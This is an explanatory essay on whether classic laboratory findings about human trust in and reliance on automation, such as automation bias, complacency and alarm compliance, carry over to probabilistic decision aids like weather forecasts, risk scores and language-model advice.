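# Whether Findings on Trust in Automation Transfer to Probabilistic Decision Aids

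## How trust in automation was studied

Research on trust in automation examines when people let machines act or judge for them, and whether they choose the right occasions. It belongs mainly to psychology and to human factors, the study of how people work with technical systems. In its formative experiments, mostly from the 1990s and 2000s, volunteers worked with simulated cockpits, process plants and battlefields. A machine did part of the work, and the experimenters had arranged for it to fail now and then. Many of the systems people consult today instead forecast, assign risk scores or advise on matters that nobody can settle yet, and users may follow, adjust or ignore the output. Whether the older findings hold for these systems matters in practice because recommendations for designing AI systems still draw on them.

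The differences between an autopilot and a weather forecast show why findings on trust in automation might not transfer to probabilistic decision aids. If an autopilot is set to hold 10,000 feet, the altimeter shows whether it is doing so, usually within seconds, and a drop to 9,000 feet means that something has gone wrong. A dry day doesn't mean that a forecast of a 70% chance of rain has failed, because the forecast allowed for three dry days in ten. Nor does the dry day reveal much about whether 70% was the right number, since it is only a third more likely if the true chance of rain was 60% than if it was 70% (0.4 against 0.3). A person would need a record of many such days to find out whether to believe the forecaster's 70%. The autopilot also flies the aircraft itself, while someone who reads the forecast still has to decide what to do, such as whether to move a wedding indoors.

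"Error" needs a more careful definition for forecasts, because a forecast can be wrong without leading to a wrong decision. In *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*, Short (2026) had participants decide whether to close a school because of expected snow, with six inches as the threshold. A forecast of four inches followed by a fall of six leads to the wrong decision. A forecast of three inches followed by a fall of five is also off by two inches, but the school should stay open either way. Short also separated errors that come from the difficulty of predicting a noisy environment from errors that come from a faulty algorithm, reasoning that users may forgive the first kind more readily.

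### The basic terms

A decision aid gives a person information or advice and leaves the decision to that person. A forecast is a decision aid, and so is a cockpit monitor that signals a fault and recommends a response, but an autopilot is not.

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. It distinguishes trust from reliance, which is the behaviour of acting on a system's output or leaving a task to it, whatever one thinks of the system. The distinction draws on a framework from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour only as far as circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, or find that switching it on takes more effort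 than it saves. Some researchers asked people how much they trusted a system and others recorded what people did, and the two measures do not change by the same amount. Short cites a meta-analysis by Patton and Wickens (2024) in which better performance by the machine raised trust about twice as much as it raised reliance.

Reliability, in this literature, is the share of cases in which an aid's output is correct. Appropriate reliance means relying on an aid where that improves the expected result, and not relying on it where that worsens the expected result. Because the standard is the expected result, a person who acts sensibly on a good forecast and still gets wet has relied on it appropriately. With a forecast, the right action also depends on the stakes. If carrying an umbrella is a nuisance of size C and getting wet is a harm of size L, carrying it is worthwhile whenever the probability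 of rain exceeds C/L. Two people can therefore make equally good use of the same 70% forecast even if one carries an umbrella and the other doesn't.

People can rely on automation too much or too little, and Lee and See open their review with cases of each. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Parasuraman and Riley had named these failures misuse and disuse in 1997.

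Two further terms describe relying too much on automation. Automation bias is following an aid's wrong advice, or missing what it fails to report, despite available contrary evidence. Complacency is checking an automated system less than its error rate warrants. In practice, it is hard to determine how much checking is warranted. If a machine almost never fails and other work is pressing, it makes sense to check it rarely, and an operator who checks at the sensible rate will still miss some failures.

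"Calibration" has two meanings that matter for forecasts. Trust calibration is the match between a user's trust in an aid and the aid's actual capability. Lee and See call trust that exceeds capability overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. They add that trust should have resolution, so that large differences in capability produce large differences in trust, and specificity, so that it attaches to particular functions and moments rather than to the machine as a whole. Forecast calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If rain forecasts are well calibrated, it rains on 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. A well-calibrated forecast can still be nearly useless. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecast of 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be wet. A user can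 also have well-calibrated trust in a badly calibrated forecaster, by knowing how far to discount the numbers. Meteorologists, confusingly, call forecast calibration "reliability", as Murphy and Winkler did in the title of a 1977 paper on rain forecasts.

### Choosing between automatic and manual control

Lee and Moray used a simulated pasteurisation plant for the classic demonstration of the link between trust and reliance, in experiments published in 1992 and 1994. The plant was a microworld, a simplified version of a real system that keeps the essential elements and drops the complications that would make a controlled experiment impossible. Operators could leave its controllers on automatic or take over by hand. The experimenters programmed temporary and continuous faults into the plant and collected trust ratings as the operators worked.

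Trust rose steadily while the plant ran at 75 to 80% efficiency. A fault lowered it, but it recovered soon afterwards. In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, a doctoral thesis covering four experiments with the plant, Lee (1992) found that a fault affected trust over several trials, so trust did not depend only on the most recent trial. Lee and Moray expressed this as a "trust transfer function", a time-series equation for how trust changes in response to events in the plant.

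Operators tended to use automatic control when they trusted it more than they trusted their own manual control, and to take over when their self-confidence was greater. In the thesis's second experiment, a time-series model built from trust, self-confidence and each operator's standing bias accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in the use of three automatic controllers. A third experiment reproduced the result with different faults. These figures are high for a model of behaviour, but they can't be credited to trust alone, since the model also included each operator's bias, which corresponded to their general attitude towards automation. Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, later developed the idea into a fuller mathematical model, in which a preference for automatic or manual control evolves over a series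 of decisions.

The rule compares two attitudes without referring to fixed right answers, so a farmer weighing a forecast against a personal reading of the sky could make the same comparison. In the plant, though, operators had steady evidence about both sides, because each trial showed how well the automatic controllers performed or, after a takeover, how well the operator did. The fourth experiment in the thesis examined how operators gathered such evidence. They monitored a controller more often when they did not trust it. Distrust therefore led them to collect information that might correct it, at least where checking took little effort and the display was informative.

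Other results from simulated pasteurisers are less firm. Muir had predicted in 1987 that trust in a machine would develop as it does between people, from predictability through dependability to faith. Muir and Moray (1996) found nearly the reverse, with faith important early on. Lee and See attribute this to operators having read a description of the machine's purpose before they experienced its performance. In *Revisiting human-machine trust* (2021), a separate team, Lee, Yamani and colleagues, followed the 1996 procedure with undergraduates and found that dependability, not faith, best predicted overall trust. Because these findings differ even within one simulated plant, it is doubtful that they transfer to a different kind of aid.

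Trust also predicted delegation more strongly when operators believed they were delegating to a machine rather than to a person. Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000) let participants in a semi-automatic pasteurisation plant hand over a pump either to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another operator, which was in fact the same controller. One explanation is that people feel they keep the final responsibility when they work with a machine but share it when they work with a colleague.

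### Missed failures and wrong directives

The plant operators chose when to use automation, but in many workplaces it is simply on, and people have to notice when it fails. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, studied this task with 40 people and a flight simulation on a personal computer. In four 30-minute sessions, participants steered by hand and managed fuel while an automatic routine watched for system malfunctions. They also had to catch the malfunctions it missed. For some participants, the routine's reliability stayed constant, either high (87.5% of malfunctions detected) or low (about 56%). For others, it alternated between the two levels every ten minutes.

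After about 20 minutes, people using the routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people using the one with changing reliability. When monitoring was the only task, everyone detected failures efficiently and the pattern of reliability made no difference. Together, these results suggest that the tasks competed for attention, and that people stopped checking the routine when they had other things to do and nothing in its behaviour prompted them to look again.

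Parasuraman and colleagues presented this as the first empirical evidence of how complacency affects performance. The missed failures show that people did not look at the right moment, but to establish complacency in the strict sense, the study would also have had to show that they looked less often than they should have, given two other tasks and a routine that caught most of the malfunctions. People's attitudes were also a poor guide to their performance. Lee and See report a companion study by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993), in which people who scored high on a questionnaire meant to measure a tendency to complacency detected 53.4% of the failures under constant reliability, while those who scored low detected 18.7%.

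A monitoring experiment of this kind does not show whether people would have missed the same events without automation. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, tested this by comparing participants with and without an aid. Skitka describes the procedure in *Automation*, a final report on research for NASA's Ames Research Center. Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They kept a moving circle on target with a joystick, watched four gauges, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a waypoint on a map. Half had a monitoring aid that announced events and told them what to do, while the other half had only the instruments.

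The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. On six other occasions it gave a wrong directive, such as an instruction to respond to a gauge that was reading normally. The experimenters told the aided students that the aid could err in both ways and that the gauges and the map were always right. Students made an omission error when they missed an unannounced event and a commission error when they obeyed a wrong directive.

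Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one followed none. The scoring of omissions was lenient, since any response to an event, right or wrong, counted as noticing it.

The aid still improved students' overall performance. On the 88 events that it handled correctly, aided students responded correctly to 83.03 on average and unaided students to 71.85. Over all 100 events, the averages were 88.67 and 83.68. Aided students therefore got about eleven more of the 88 events right, but about six fewer of the other 12. Skitka and colleagues wrote in the abstract of their 1999 article that participants without automation had outperformed those with it. That is true for the events on which the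 aid erred, but not for all 100 events together.

The students did better relying on the aid than having no aid, but when its directive was wrong, obeying it was strictly worse than taking the announcement as a prompt to check a gauge. Skitka could call obeying a wrong directive an error because an infallible source was on the same screen. No such source exists for tomorrow's rain, so a person who carries an umbrella because of a 70% forecast has not overlooked one.

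On average, the students estimated the aid's reliability at about 81 or 82%, when it was 94%. By that measure they trusted it too little, yet they followed most of its wrong directives, which is hard to explain if reliance simply follows from trust. Differences between students did run in the expected direction. Students who thought the aid gave more wrong directives followed fewer of them (a correlation of −0.44), and students who felt that the aid took over responsibility followed more (0.66).

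Skitka then tested remedies with 144 students, who flew alone or in pairs. Having a second crew member made no difference to either kind of error, and neither did printing "Verify" beside each directive or telling participants that they must check. Explicitly teaching students about omission and commission errors reduced the number of wrong directives they followed to 2.59 of six, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but did not change omissions. This makes sense, because a directive gives people something to check, while nothing prompts them to look for an unannounced event.

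Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) reported the original experiment, which used 80 student volunteers, as a matter of flight safety. Researchers have also tested trained operators, but in this early report Aviation Today already assumed that a finding from undergraduates using a joystick would apply to airline cockpits.

### Advice about soldiers and targets

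Researchers also used military tasks to study trust in machines that judge uncertain cases. In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) ran three studies in which students at Cameron University in Oklahoma looked at slides of terrain at nearby Fort Sill and judged, with the help of a decision aid, whether a camouflaged soldier was present. The students initially considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. The explanation increased their trust in the aid and their reliance on it, even when this was unwarranted.

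The students at Cameron University erred in the opposite direction from those in the flight simulation. One plausible reason is that they watched the aid make its mistakes, whereas in the flight task only a person who checked the gauges would discover that a directive was wrong, and many did not check. If so, forecasts pose a problem, because everyone sees a dry day after a 70% forecast of rain and it looks like a mistake, even though it is hardly evidence against the forecaster.

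The slides also left people less certain than the gauges did. Each slide had a fixed answer, since a soldier was either present or not, but camouflage made that answer hard to see. Students had to weigh the aid's judgment against their own uncertain impression, and in that respect they were closer to the user of a risk score than to a pilot with a working altimeter. What people say about such aids can also be misleading. Lee and See cite an earlier study by Dzindolet and others in which people said they preferred automated aids to human ones but disused the automated aids more.

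*Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (2007), by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, examined decisions about targets rather than their detection. Eighteen participants chose which targets to engage. One form of support organised the relevant information without recommending a choice. Three others recommended a choice, with increasing directness. The support was correct in either 60% or 80% of cases. Reliable support of every kind sped up decisions. When the 80% version failed, accuracy fell more with a recommendation than with information alone. When the 60% version failed, accuracy fell with both.

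The resulting practical advice was to give users information instead of recommendations wherever designers cannot guarantee that a recommendation will be right. A probability of rain seems to be information without a recommendation. If the finding transfers, people should recover from a poor forecast more easily than from a poor instruction. But that depends on whether users treat "70%" as information. Many may read it as "rain", in which case the forecast works as a recommendation.

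### Which systems the field studied

These famous experiments may not be typical of the field. Hoff and Bashir's 2015 review covered 127 studies. Combat identification aids, which help a soldier tell friend from foe, made up 24.4% of them, general decision aids 19.7%, and systems for managing faults 18.9%. Together, these three groups accounted for 80 studies, or 63%. In 74.8% of the studies, the machine automated decision selection, meaning that it recommended or picked a course of action rather than only gathering or analysing information.

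The census partly supports the usual picture of the field. The dominant tasks were telling friend from foe and detecting faults, which both have definite answers. But autopilots are less typical of the field than their reputation suggests. Roughly three in four studies concerned machines that select a decision, which are closer to a present-day advisory system than to a device that holds an altitude. A fifth of the studies concerned general decision aids, a mixed category that may or may not have involved uncertain outcomes. The census therefore shows what the machines did, but not how uncertain their environments were.

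Counting studies of different systems also cannot show whether the type of system matters. That requires comparing several types within one study, preferably with the same participants. Pak (2017), in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*, noted that researchers had occasionally used consumer settings, or participants who matched the intended users, but had not examined differences between domains within one study. But several theoretical models of trust in automation, including Hoff and Bashir's, give reason to expect such differences.

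Lee and See concluded that trust's influence was not an artefact of the laboratory, since it had explained behaviour in laboratory tasks, in driving simulators with imperfect traffic information, and in field studies of ships, cockpits and process plants. They also warned that laboratory data need careful assessment before anyone applies them to real operations, because trust partly depends on long experience, on procedures and on what other people pass on. These positions are compatible, because trust may matter everywhere even if the things that raise or lower it vary from place to place.

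Lee and See's theory of trust in automation addressed uncertainty from the start. They argued that trust matters least in well-structured, stable environments, where people can follow procedures, and most where complexity and unexpected events make full understanding impractical. The criticism that this research concerned only orderly tasks may therefore apply to the experiments, but not to their theory.

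### The argument against transfer

The case for doubting that the older findings apply to probabilistic aids has three steps:

1. The evidence comes from structured, deterministic tasks, in which each case had a right answer.
2. Probabilistic aids differ from the machines in those tasks in ways that affect how people come to rely on them.
3. The findings therefore cannot be assumed to hold for probabilistic aids.

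This conclusion concerns only what anyone may take for granted, so it would remain true even if every one of the findings turned out to hold for forecasts and risk scores. It is easy to overstate by treating a lack of evidence that a finding holds as proof that it does not.

The experiments can roughly be described as deterministic, but the word has several meanings and fits some experiments better than others. It fits the gauges in the flight simulation very well and the camouflaged soldier task less well. The pasteurisation plant task also fits less neatly, because it required good control over time rather than a series of right answers.

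A difference between probabilistic aids and other automation affects whether a finding about reliance transfers only if it changes the mechanism behind that finding. The commission errors in the flight simulation required contrary evidence that the students could have consulted. Without that evidence, the same behaviour may be reasonable. The loss of trust at Cameron University required errors that people could recognise. The comparison of trust with self-confidence seems to require neither condition, so there is no reason to expect that either all of these findings transfer or none do.

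Some patterns from the older work also appear with forecasts. In Short's two snowfall experiments, with 208 and 163 participants, people trusted and relied on a forecast aid with 90% reliability more than one with 70%, and made more accurate decisions with it. They also tended to rely on the better aid less than they should have. These results give some support for transfer, but the aid predicted an amount of snow that participants could compare with a six-inch threshold, so the task still reduced the forecast to something close to a yes or no.

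Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026) make a current version of the argument in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*. Bashir also co-authored the 2015 census. The three argue that much of the foundational research grew out of structured tasks, fairly stable feedback or situations with a single source of information. AI systems in risky settings, by contrast, often work under uncertainty, produce probabilistic or generated output, and leave users to reconcile it with other sources that may disagree. Their term "structured" is safer than "deterministic", which others use. Their contrast with single-source situations is more doubtful, because in the flight simulation the aid contradicted the gauges six times per participant, and those contradictions produced the best-known evidence of automation bias.

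Fike and colleagues acknowledge that their own evidence is limited. They searched one database in November 2025, kept six studies after screening, and describe the result as a focused qualitative review, not a systematic one. By their tabulation, only two of the six provided evidence on how reliance behaviour shifted. Only one of those two, Klingbeil and others (2024), deliberately introduced AI errors, and in that study reliance fell less than reported trust did. None of the six used a formal measure of forecast calibration. The manipulations that Fike and colleagues list also don't include a comparison of a probabilistic aid with a deterministic one, which the argument's second step depends on.

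## What "deterministic" and "probabilistic" can mean

The argument against transfer starts from the claim that the older experiments used deterministic tasks, while present-day aids are probabilistic. Writers who draw this contrast mean different things by it. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, contrasts autopilots and industrial robots that follow scripted rules with machine learning systems, which make predictions from data without explicit programming. *What Motivates People to Trust 'AI' Systems?* (2024) uses "probabilistic automation" for machine learning systems in general, although many of them output a plain yes or no. *What Needs Attention?* (2025), a study of software developers, cites both the uncertainty and the variability of AI tools as reasons findings on automation may not carry over. *The User-In-Context Framework* (Fabes, Martin and Costanzo, 2026)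 describes the older systems in terms of bounded tasks with outputs that are fairly easy to measure, and uses neither "deterministic" nor "probabilistic" for them.

Aviation research adds another meaning. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, calls the electronic side of a modern cockpit deterministic because its instruments are so reliable that a pilot can normally take the displayed altitude as fact. A pilot who judges height by looking out of the window has only probabilistic cues, which are usually but not always accurate. Mosier considers the whole cockpit a hybrid, because weather, time pressure and other people remain as uncertain as before.

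### Four properties

A risk score that adds up points by a fixed formula always gives the same output for the same input. A language model often does not, because it usually picks its words partly at random. TCAS, the collision-avoidance system in airliners, applies fixed rules to the signals it receives, but Blom, Hernandez Medel and colleagues point out that noise in those signals makes its advisories non-deterministic. Two identical encounters can therefore give TCAS different inputs and produce different advisories. Pilots rarely notice this because they never fly the same encounter twice. Users of a language model are more likely to notice varying outputs, since they can repeat a question and see the answer change.

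A machine that behaves consistently can still surprise its users. Mosier recounts the crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg, where the pilots apparently meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees. The aircraft was in a different mode, in which the same setting, "–33", produced a descent of 3,300 feet per minute. The automation followed its rules exactly, and the aircraft hit a mountain.

Tasks also differ in whether the available information is enough to determine the right answer. In the flight simulation with the monitoring aid, it was enough, because the gauges were always right. It is not enough to determine whether it will rain tomorrow, however carefully anyone studies it. In other cases, such as the slides of camouflaged soldiers, an answer already exists but the user cannot determine it. Similarly, a patient either has a tumour or doesn't, but the scan may not show which.

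The output can be a category ("friend"), an action ("climb") or a probability, and the method behind it does not determine which. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes TCAS as based on a deterministic model. TCAS extends the paths of both aircraft in straight lines, estimates how soon and how closely they will pass, and issues an advisory if both the time and the distance are small. It chooses between climbing and descending by assuming that the pilot will respond after five seconds.

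Its successor, ACAS X, uses a probabilistic model that weights many possible movements of the aircraft by likelihood. The designers assign a large penalty to a near collision and a small one to disturbing the pilots. A computer then works out in advance which action has the lowest expected penalty in each situation and stores the results in a table. In flight, the system estimates the situation once a second and looks up the action. The engineers class TCAS as deterministic and ACAS X as probabilistic, but the pilot gets an instruction such as "climb" from either one.

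It also matters how soon and how clearly users learn the right answer. Someone who reads a forecast of a 70% chance of rain knows by the next evening whether it rained, but not whether 70% was the right probability. A pilot who obeys an instruction to climb to avoid a collision usually can't tell whether the aircraft would have collided otherwise. A court that releases a defendant may learn months later whether that person returned for trial, but if it detains the defendant, it never learns whether they would have returned.

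### Seven cases

The table classifies seven systems by these properties. The entries describe typical versions, and individual products differ.

| System | Same output for the same input? | Does the information fix the right answer? | Form of the output | Does the user soon and clearly learn the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude hold | Yes | Yes, if the instruments work | Action | Yes, within seconds |
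| Collision alert | Yes for the same signals, not always for the same encounter | No, it depends on what both crews do next | Action | Rarely, because obeying it removes the evidence |
| Combat identification aid | Usually | Often not, although the target's identity is a fact | Category | Often in the laboratory, less often in combat |
| Weather forecast | Usually | No | Probability or amount | The weather, yes; whether the probability was right, no |
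| Pretrial risk score | Yes | No, the defendant has not acted yet | Score that stands for a probability | Late, and only for people released |
| AI reading of a scan | Usually | Sometimes; other tests may settle it | Category, score or both | Often late, and only for patients who are followed up |
| Language model's advice | Often not | Depends on the question | Text, usually without a probability | Depends on the question, often never |

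Altitude hold is the only system in the table that is deterministic in every respect. None of the others is probabilistic in every respect, though a language model comes close when someone asks it for the probability of a distant event. The other systems mix deterministic and probabilistic properties in various ways. A risk score uses a fixed formula to predict an outcome that is not yet settled. A language model may word its answer differently each time someone asks for the capital of Australia, even though the answer is a settled fact. A weather forecast gives a probability of rain, and people learn whether it rained by the end of the forecast period. An AI system may report "no tumour" without qualification, and it may take years to find out whether the report was correct.

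The cockpit collision alert system, TCAS, is a classic example of automation, but it has to act on uncertain information. Olszta and Olson (2011), in *Characterization and Analysis of Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance Resolution Advisories*, examined 36,689 TCAS advisories from five busy areas of American airspace. About three quarters probably arose from normal, safe spacing between aircraft. In about 66% of all cases, the aircraft passed 500 feet apart vertically, a standard separation that is inside the system's alerting threshold of at least 600 feet. In another 7%, they were 1,000 feet apart, typically after one of them had levelled off as planned. TCAS has no information about whether a crew plans to level off, so it extrapolates the current climb or descent and issues an advisory.

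The International Civil Aviation Organization calls these advisories "unnecessary", meaning that they met the technical specifications although there was no risk of collision. By this definition, an alert can be unneeded without being a malfunction.

### Alarms as uncertain evidence

The main objection to the first premise is that many laboratory aids were already probabilistic from the participant's point of view. Experimenters programmed them to err on some trials, and participants could not predict which. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, gave 12 student pilots a traffic display with an alert that was right about 75% of the time. Its errors were random and split evenly between missed conflicts and false alarms. The researchers told the pilots that the alert was imperfect, so a pilot who saw or heard it could conclude only that a conflict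 was likely.

Researchers had used signal detection theory to analyse alarms as uncertain evidence long before this. The theory describes a detector that takes a noisy measurement and classifies it as coming from a signal, such as a fault, or from noise alone. Signals tend to produce higher measurements than noise alone, but the two distributions overlap. The detector's sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the means of the two distributions, measured in standard deviations. An alarm goes off when the measurement passes a threshold, so lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms.

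In *Systems with Human Monitors*, Sorkin and Woods (1985) applied the theory to a person and an alarm together. They modelled both as detectors on noisy channels that are partly correlated, since the person and the alarm observe the same process by different means. They showed that the threshold at which the alarm performs best alone, which designers usually chose, is not the best for the pair, and that the right setting depends on the person's workload. In this analysis, the alarm supplies one piece of evidence, which the person combines with others.

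In Meyer's (2001) *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, students sorted items in a simulated production task with the help of a warning indicator. They adjusted only partly to how informative the warnings were, and kept responding to warnings that carried no information. The results suggested that trust in a warning system has two dimensions, compliance and reliance. Compliance is acting on a warning. Reliance, which has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere in the literature, is taking the absence of a warning as a sign that all is well. Meyer later built a general analysis of warnings on this distinction in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*.

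Compliance makes sense if a fault is likely when the alarm sounds, and reliance in Meyer's sense makes sense if a fault is unlikely when it doesn't. An aid's overall reliability can conceal the difference between these probabilities. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) reports an experiment in which 32 students tracked a moving target while watching a hard-to-read gauge for system failures. Two of the aids tested were each right on 60% of 80 trials. One gave 40 correct alarms and 32 false ones but never missed a failure, while the other never gave a false alarm but missed 32 of 40 failures. The first aid's alarms were therefore right 56% of the time and its silence was always right, whereas the second aid's alarms were always right and its silence was right 56% of the time.

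Users of the aid with false alarms tracked the target worse during its silent periods than users of a perfect aid did, which suggests that they kept checking the gauge. If they had responded only to the relevant probability, they would have relaxed whenever the aid was silent. False alarms reduced both compliance and reliance in Meyer's sense. Each group had only about eight people, but the result fits earlier studies that Dixon and colleagues cite. Dixon and colleagues also describe diagnostic aids as working in "a world of imperfect probabilistic information", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that this research concerned deterministic machines.

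The alarm in one factory task was even closer to a forecast. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019), 60 students judged whether products were intact or defective from the length of a rectangle. Defective items were longer on average, but the lengths overlapped, so even careful inspection could not settle every case. A light turned red for a suspected defect and green otherwise. In the less accurate of two versions, 60% of the items with a red light were defective, compared with 23% of those with a green light. Anyone who knew these figures could read the red light as a forecast of a 60% chance of a defect and the green light as a forecast of a 23% chance.

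Even the feedback in this task could mislead people the way a dry day does. Students gained one point for each correct decision, lost one for rejecting an intact item and lost two for accepting a defective one. For a student who relied only on the less accurate light, the expected score for an item under a red light was 0.2 points if rejected (0.6 − 0.4) and −0.8 if accepted (0.4 − 1.2). That student should therefore have rejected every such item, but the screen would have shown "incorrect" after four in ten of those decisions.

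The objection therefore defeats the claim that the laboratory aids were deterministic for the people who used them, but some differences between those aids and a forecast remain. Signal detection theory divides the true states of the world into two non-overlapping categories, signal and noise (Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock, 2000, *Fuzzy signal detection theory*). Every rectangle came from one distribution or the other, and the experimenters knew which. The students also made 100 decisions with each light and learned the answer after every one, whereas seeing the outcomes of 100 daily rain forecasts would take more than three months.

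Experimenters also decided how often an aid would err, whereas a forecast's accuracy is limited partly by how predictable the events themselves are. Wickens and Colcombe note that the further ahead a conflict alert has to predict, the less certain the aircraft's positions become and the less reliable the alert will be. They set the alert's reliability at 75% in their experiment, but in use it would vary with the traffic and how far ahead the alert predicted, so a pilot could not count on a single figure.

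### One system, two descriptions

Suppose a well-calibrated forecaster issues only two forecasts, a 70% and a 30% chance of rain. Someone replaces the numbers with a sign that reads "rain" on the 70% days and "no rain" on the 30% days. The sign will be right on 70% of days, so an experimenter would describe it as an aid with 70% reliability. When a "rain" day turns out dry, the sign has given a false alarm, but the 70% forecast it replaced was not an error.

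In this example, both versions of the aid use the same data and the same calculation, so the difference between them cannot come from their information about the weather. Anyone who knows the sign's record can translate its two messages back into 70% and 30%. With a wider range of forecasts, the sign would lose information. If half the "rain" days had a forecast of 85% and half had one of 55%, the sign would still be right on 70% of them. But someone who considers taking precautions 60% as bad as getting wet should take them on the 85% days and not on the 55% days, and the sign would not show which days were which.

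The display matters even with only two forecasts. If the forecaster is well calibrated, a person who sees "70%" knows from the first day how often to expect rain, while a person who sees "rain" has to learn this from experience or from someone else. Experimenters can supply the missing information. Dixon and colleagues told participants whether an imperfect aid would err through false alarms or misses, but not how often.

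Wickens and Colcombe's experiment shows how the display can also change what counts as an error. In one condition, the alert had a third level, effectively a "maybe", for aircraft that would pass close to the three-mile limit. Of 47 conflicts, 30 produced a full alert, ten a "maybe" and seven no alert. For the same aircraft and alerts, the hit rate was 64% if "maybe" counted as no, 85% if it counted as yes, and 74% if half of these cases counted each way. A conflict followed ten of the 21 "maybe" alerts, so the message worked much like a 50% forecast, which neither outcome would make wrong.

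Whether a dry day counts against the aid depends on the user's standard of success. Someone who marks each output as right or wrong will count the dry day against the sign and probably against the forecast too, while someone who judges the whole record will not count it against either. People can also judge alarms by their whole record. Designers often set alarm thresholds low because they consider a miss worse than a false alarm, and Wickens and Colcombe report that in some air traffic control systems well over half the alarms may be false. A controller who knows the reason for the setting need not take each false alarm as evidence that the system is broken.

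Some engineers already judge AI systems in this way. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), based on interviews with practitioners, describes an approach it calls statistical trust, in which a system succeeds if its outputs stay within an acceptable distribution, and monitoring has to detect any drift away from it. Of the approaches it identifies, the study describes this one as the hardest to put into practice, because the organisation around the system has to accept the same standard. An individual user who is not thinking about the system's record over many uses may find the approach no easier to apply.

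Unlike a deterministic aid, a probability forecast has no definite reliability until someone chooses a threshold, whatever the user's attitude. A 70% forecast followed by rain is correct if every forecast above 50% counts as "rain", but a miss if only forecasts above 80% count. Researchers can score forecasts in other ways, but findings about how people respond to an aid's reliability do not automatically apply to those scores.

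### The premise restated

The first premise is defensible if it describes the experimental conditions without using the word "deterministic". In much of the formative research, the experimenters had a fixed answer key with one correct response for each case, the aid's reliability stayed the same or changed on a schedule, and participants could promptly learn whether the aid had been right. These conditions are close to what Fike and colleagues mean by structured tasks with stable feedback, and they can hold even when an aid errs at random.

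Some experiments lacked one of these conditions. The pasteurisation plant experiment had no single correct response, and in the flight simulation, students got prompt feedback only if they checked the gauges. Anyone who applies the premise to a finding therefore has to check it against the experiment behind that finding.

Weather forecasts come fairly close to meeting these conditions. Users learn the outcome quickly and can gain experience with the same forecaster, but the right response depends on their own stakes. A judge who uses a risk score waits much longer to learn whether a defendant reoffended or missed a hearing, and can learn this only about defendants who were released. A person who asks a language model whether to change careers may have no known answer to check the advice against, no stable track record to consult, no prompt feedback and no single correct response.

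## When a laboratory finding holds in another setting

A finding from an experiment with an answer key, steady reliability and prompt feedback may still hold where all three are missing. This is a question of external validity, the extent to which a finding holds for other people, systems, measures and settings. This list adapts the units, treatments, measurements and settings in a standard definition by Shadish and colleagues (2002), quoted in *Validity in Music Information Research Experiments* (2023).

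In automation research, the people might be undergraduates or pilots, and the treatment is the aid with its pattern of errors. The outcome might be a trust rating or a record of what people did. The setting includes circumstances such as whether a mistake loses someone a point or derails a train. The argument against transfer is mainly about treatments, because one kind of aid is replaced with another. Most tests of transfer within automation research have instead changed the people and the setting.

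Changing the outcome measure can also change the question a study answers. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) separates external validity from construct validity, which concerns whether a stand-in for a treatment or an outcome preserves the original question. If researchers want to know when people rely on an aid but only ask how much they trust it, testing more people in more places will not fix the mismatch.

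An effect may also keep its direction in a new setting but change in size. If better reliability raises reliance by 20 percentage points among students but by only two among pilots, a designer who expected the larger figure would greatly overestimate the effect on pilots. When two effects oppose each other, their sizes determine the overall result. In Skitka's flight simulation, the aid raised the rate of correct responses by about 13 percentage points on events it handled correctly and lowered it by about 52 points on the others. The aid erred on 12% of events in the experiment. If it erred on more than about 20% in another setting and both effects stayed the same size, it would do more harm than good, and the conclusion that it helps would not transfer.

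### Sampling situations as well as people

Experimenters usually recruit many people and put them all in much the same situation. The psychologist Egon Brunswik objected to this in the 1940s and 1950s. He argued that such experiments support conclusions about similar people but give little basis for conclusions about other situations, because they sample only one. He proposed representative design, in which experimenters sample situations from the environment they want to draw conclusions about. In one study of how well people judge size, an experimenter interrupted a student at irregular moments in her day and asked about whatever she was looking at, rather than objects chosen for a laboratory.

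*Kernel-based External Validity of Experimental Studies* (2026) gives the distinction a mathematical form. It treats each experimental condition as a combination of factors, some fixed and others sampled at random from a range of possible levels. A claim that a result generalises applies only to the sampled factors. In the flight simulation, the students varied but the aid was fixed, so recruiting 800 students instead of 80 would only have given a more precise result about the same aid.

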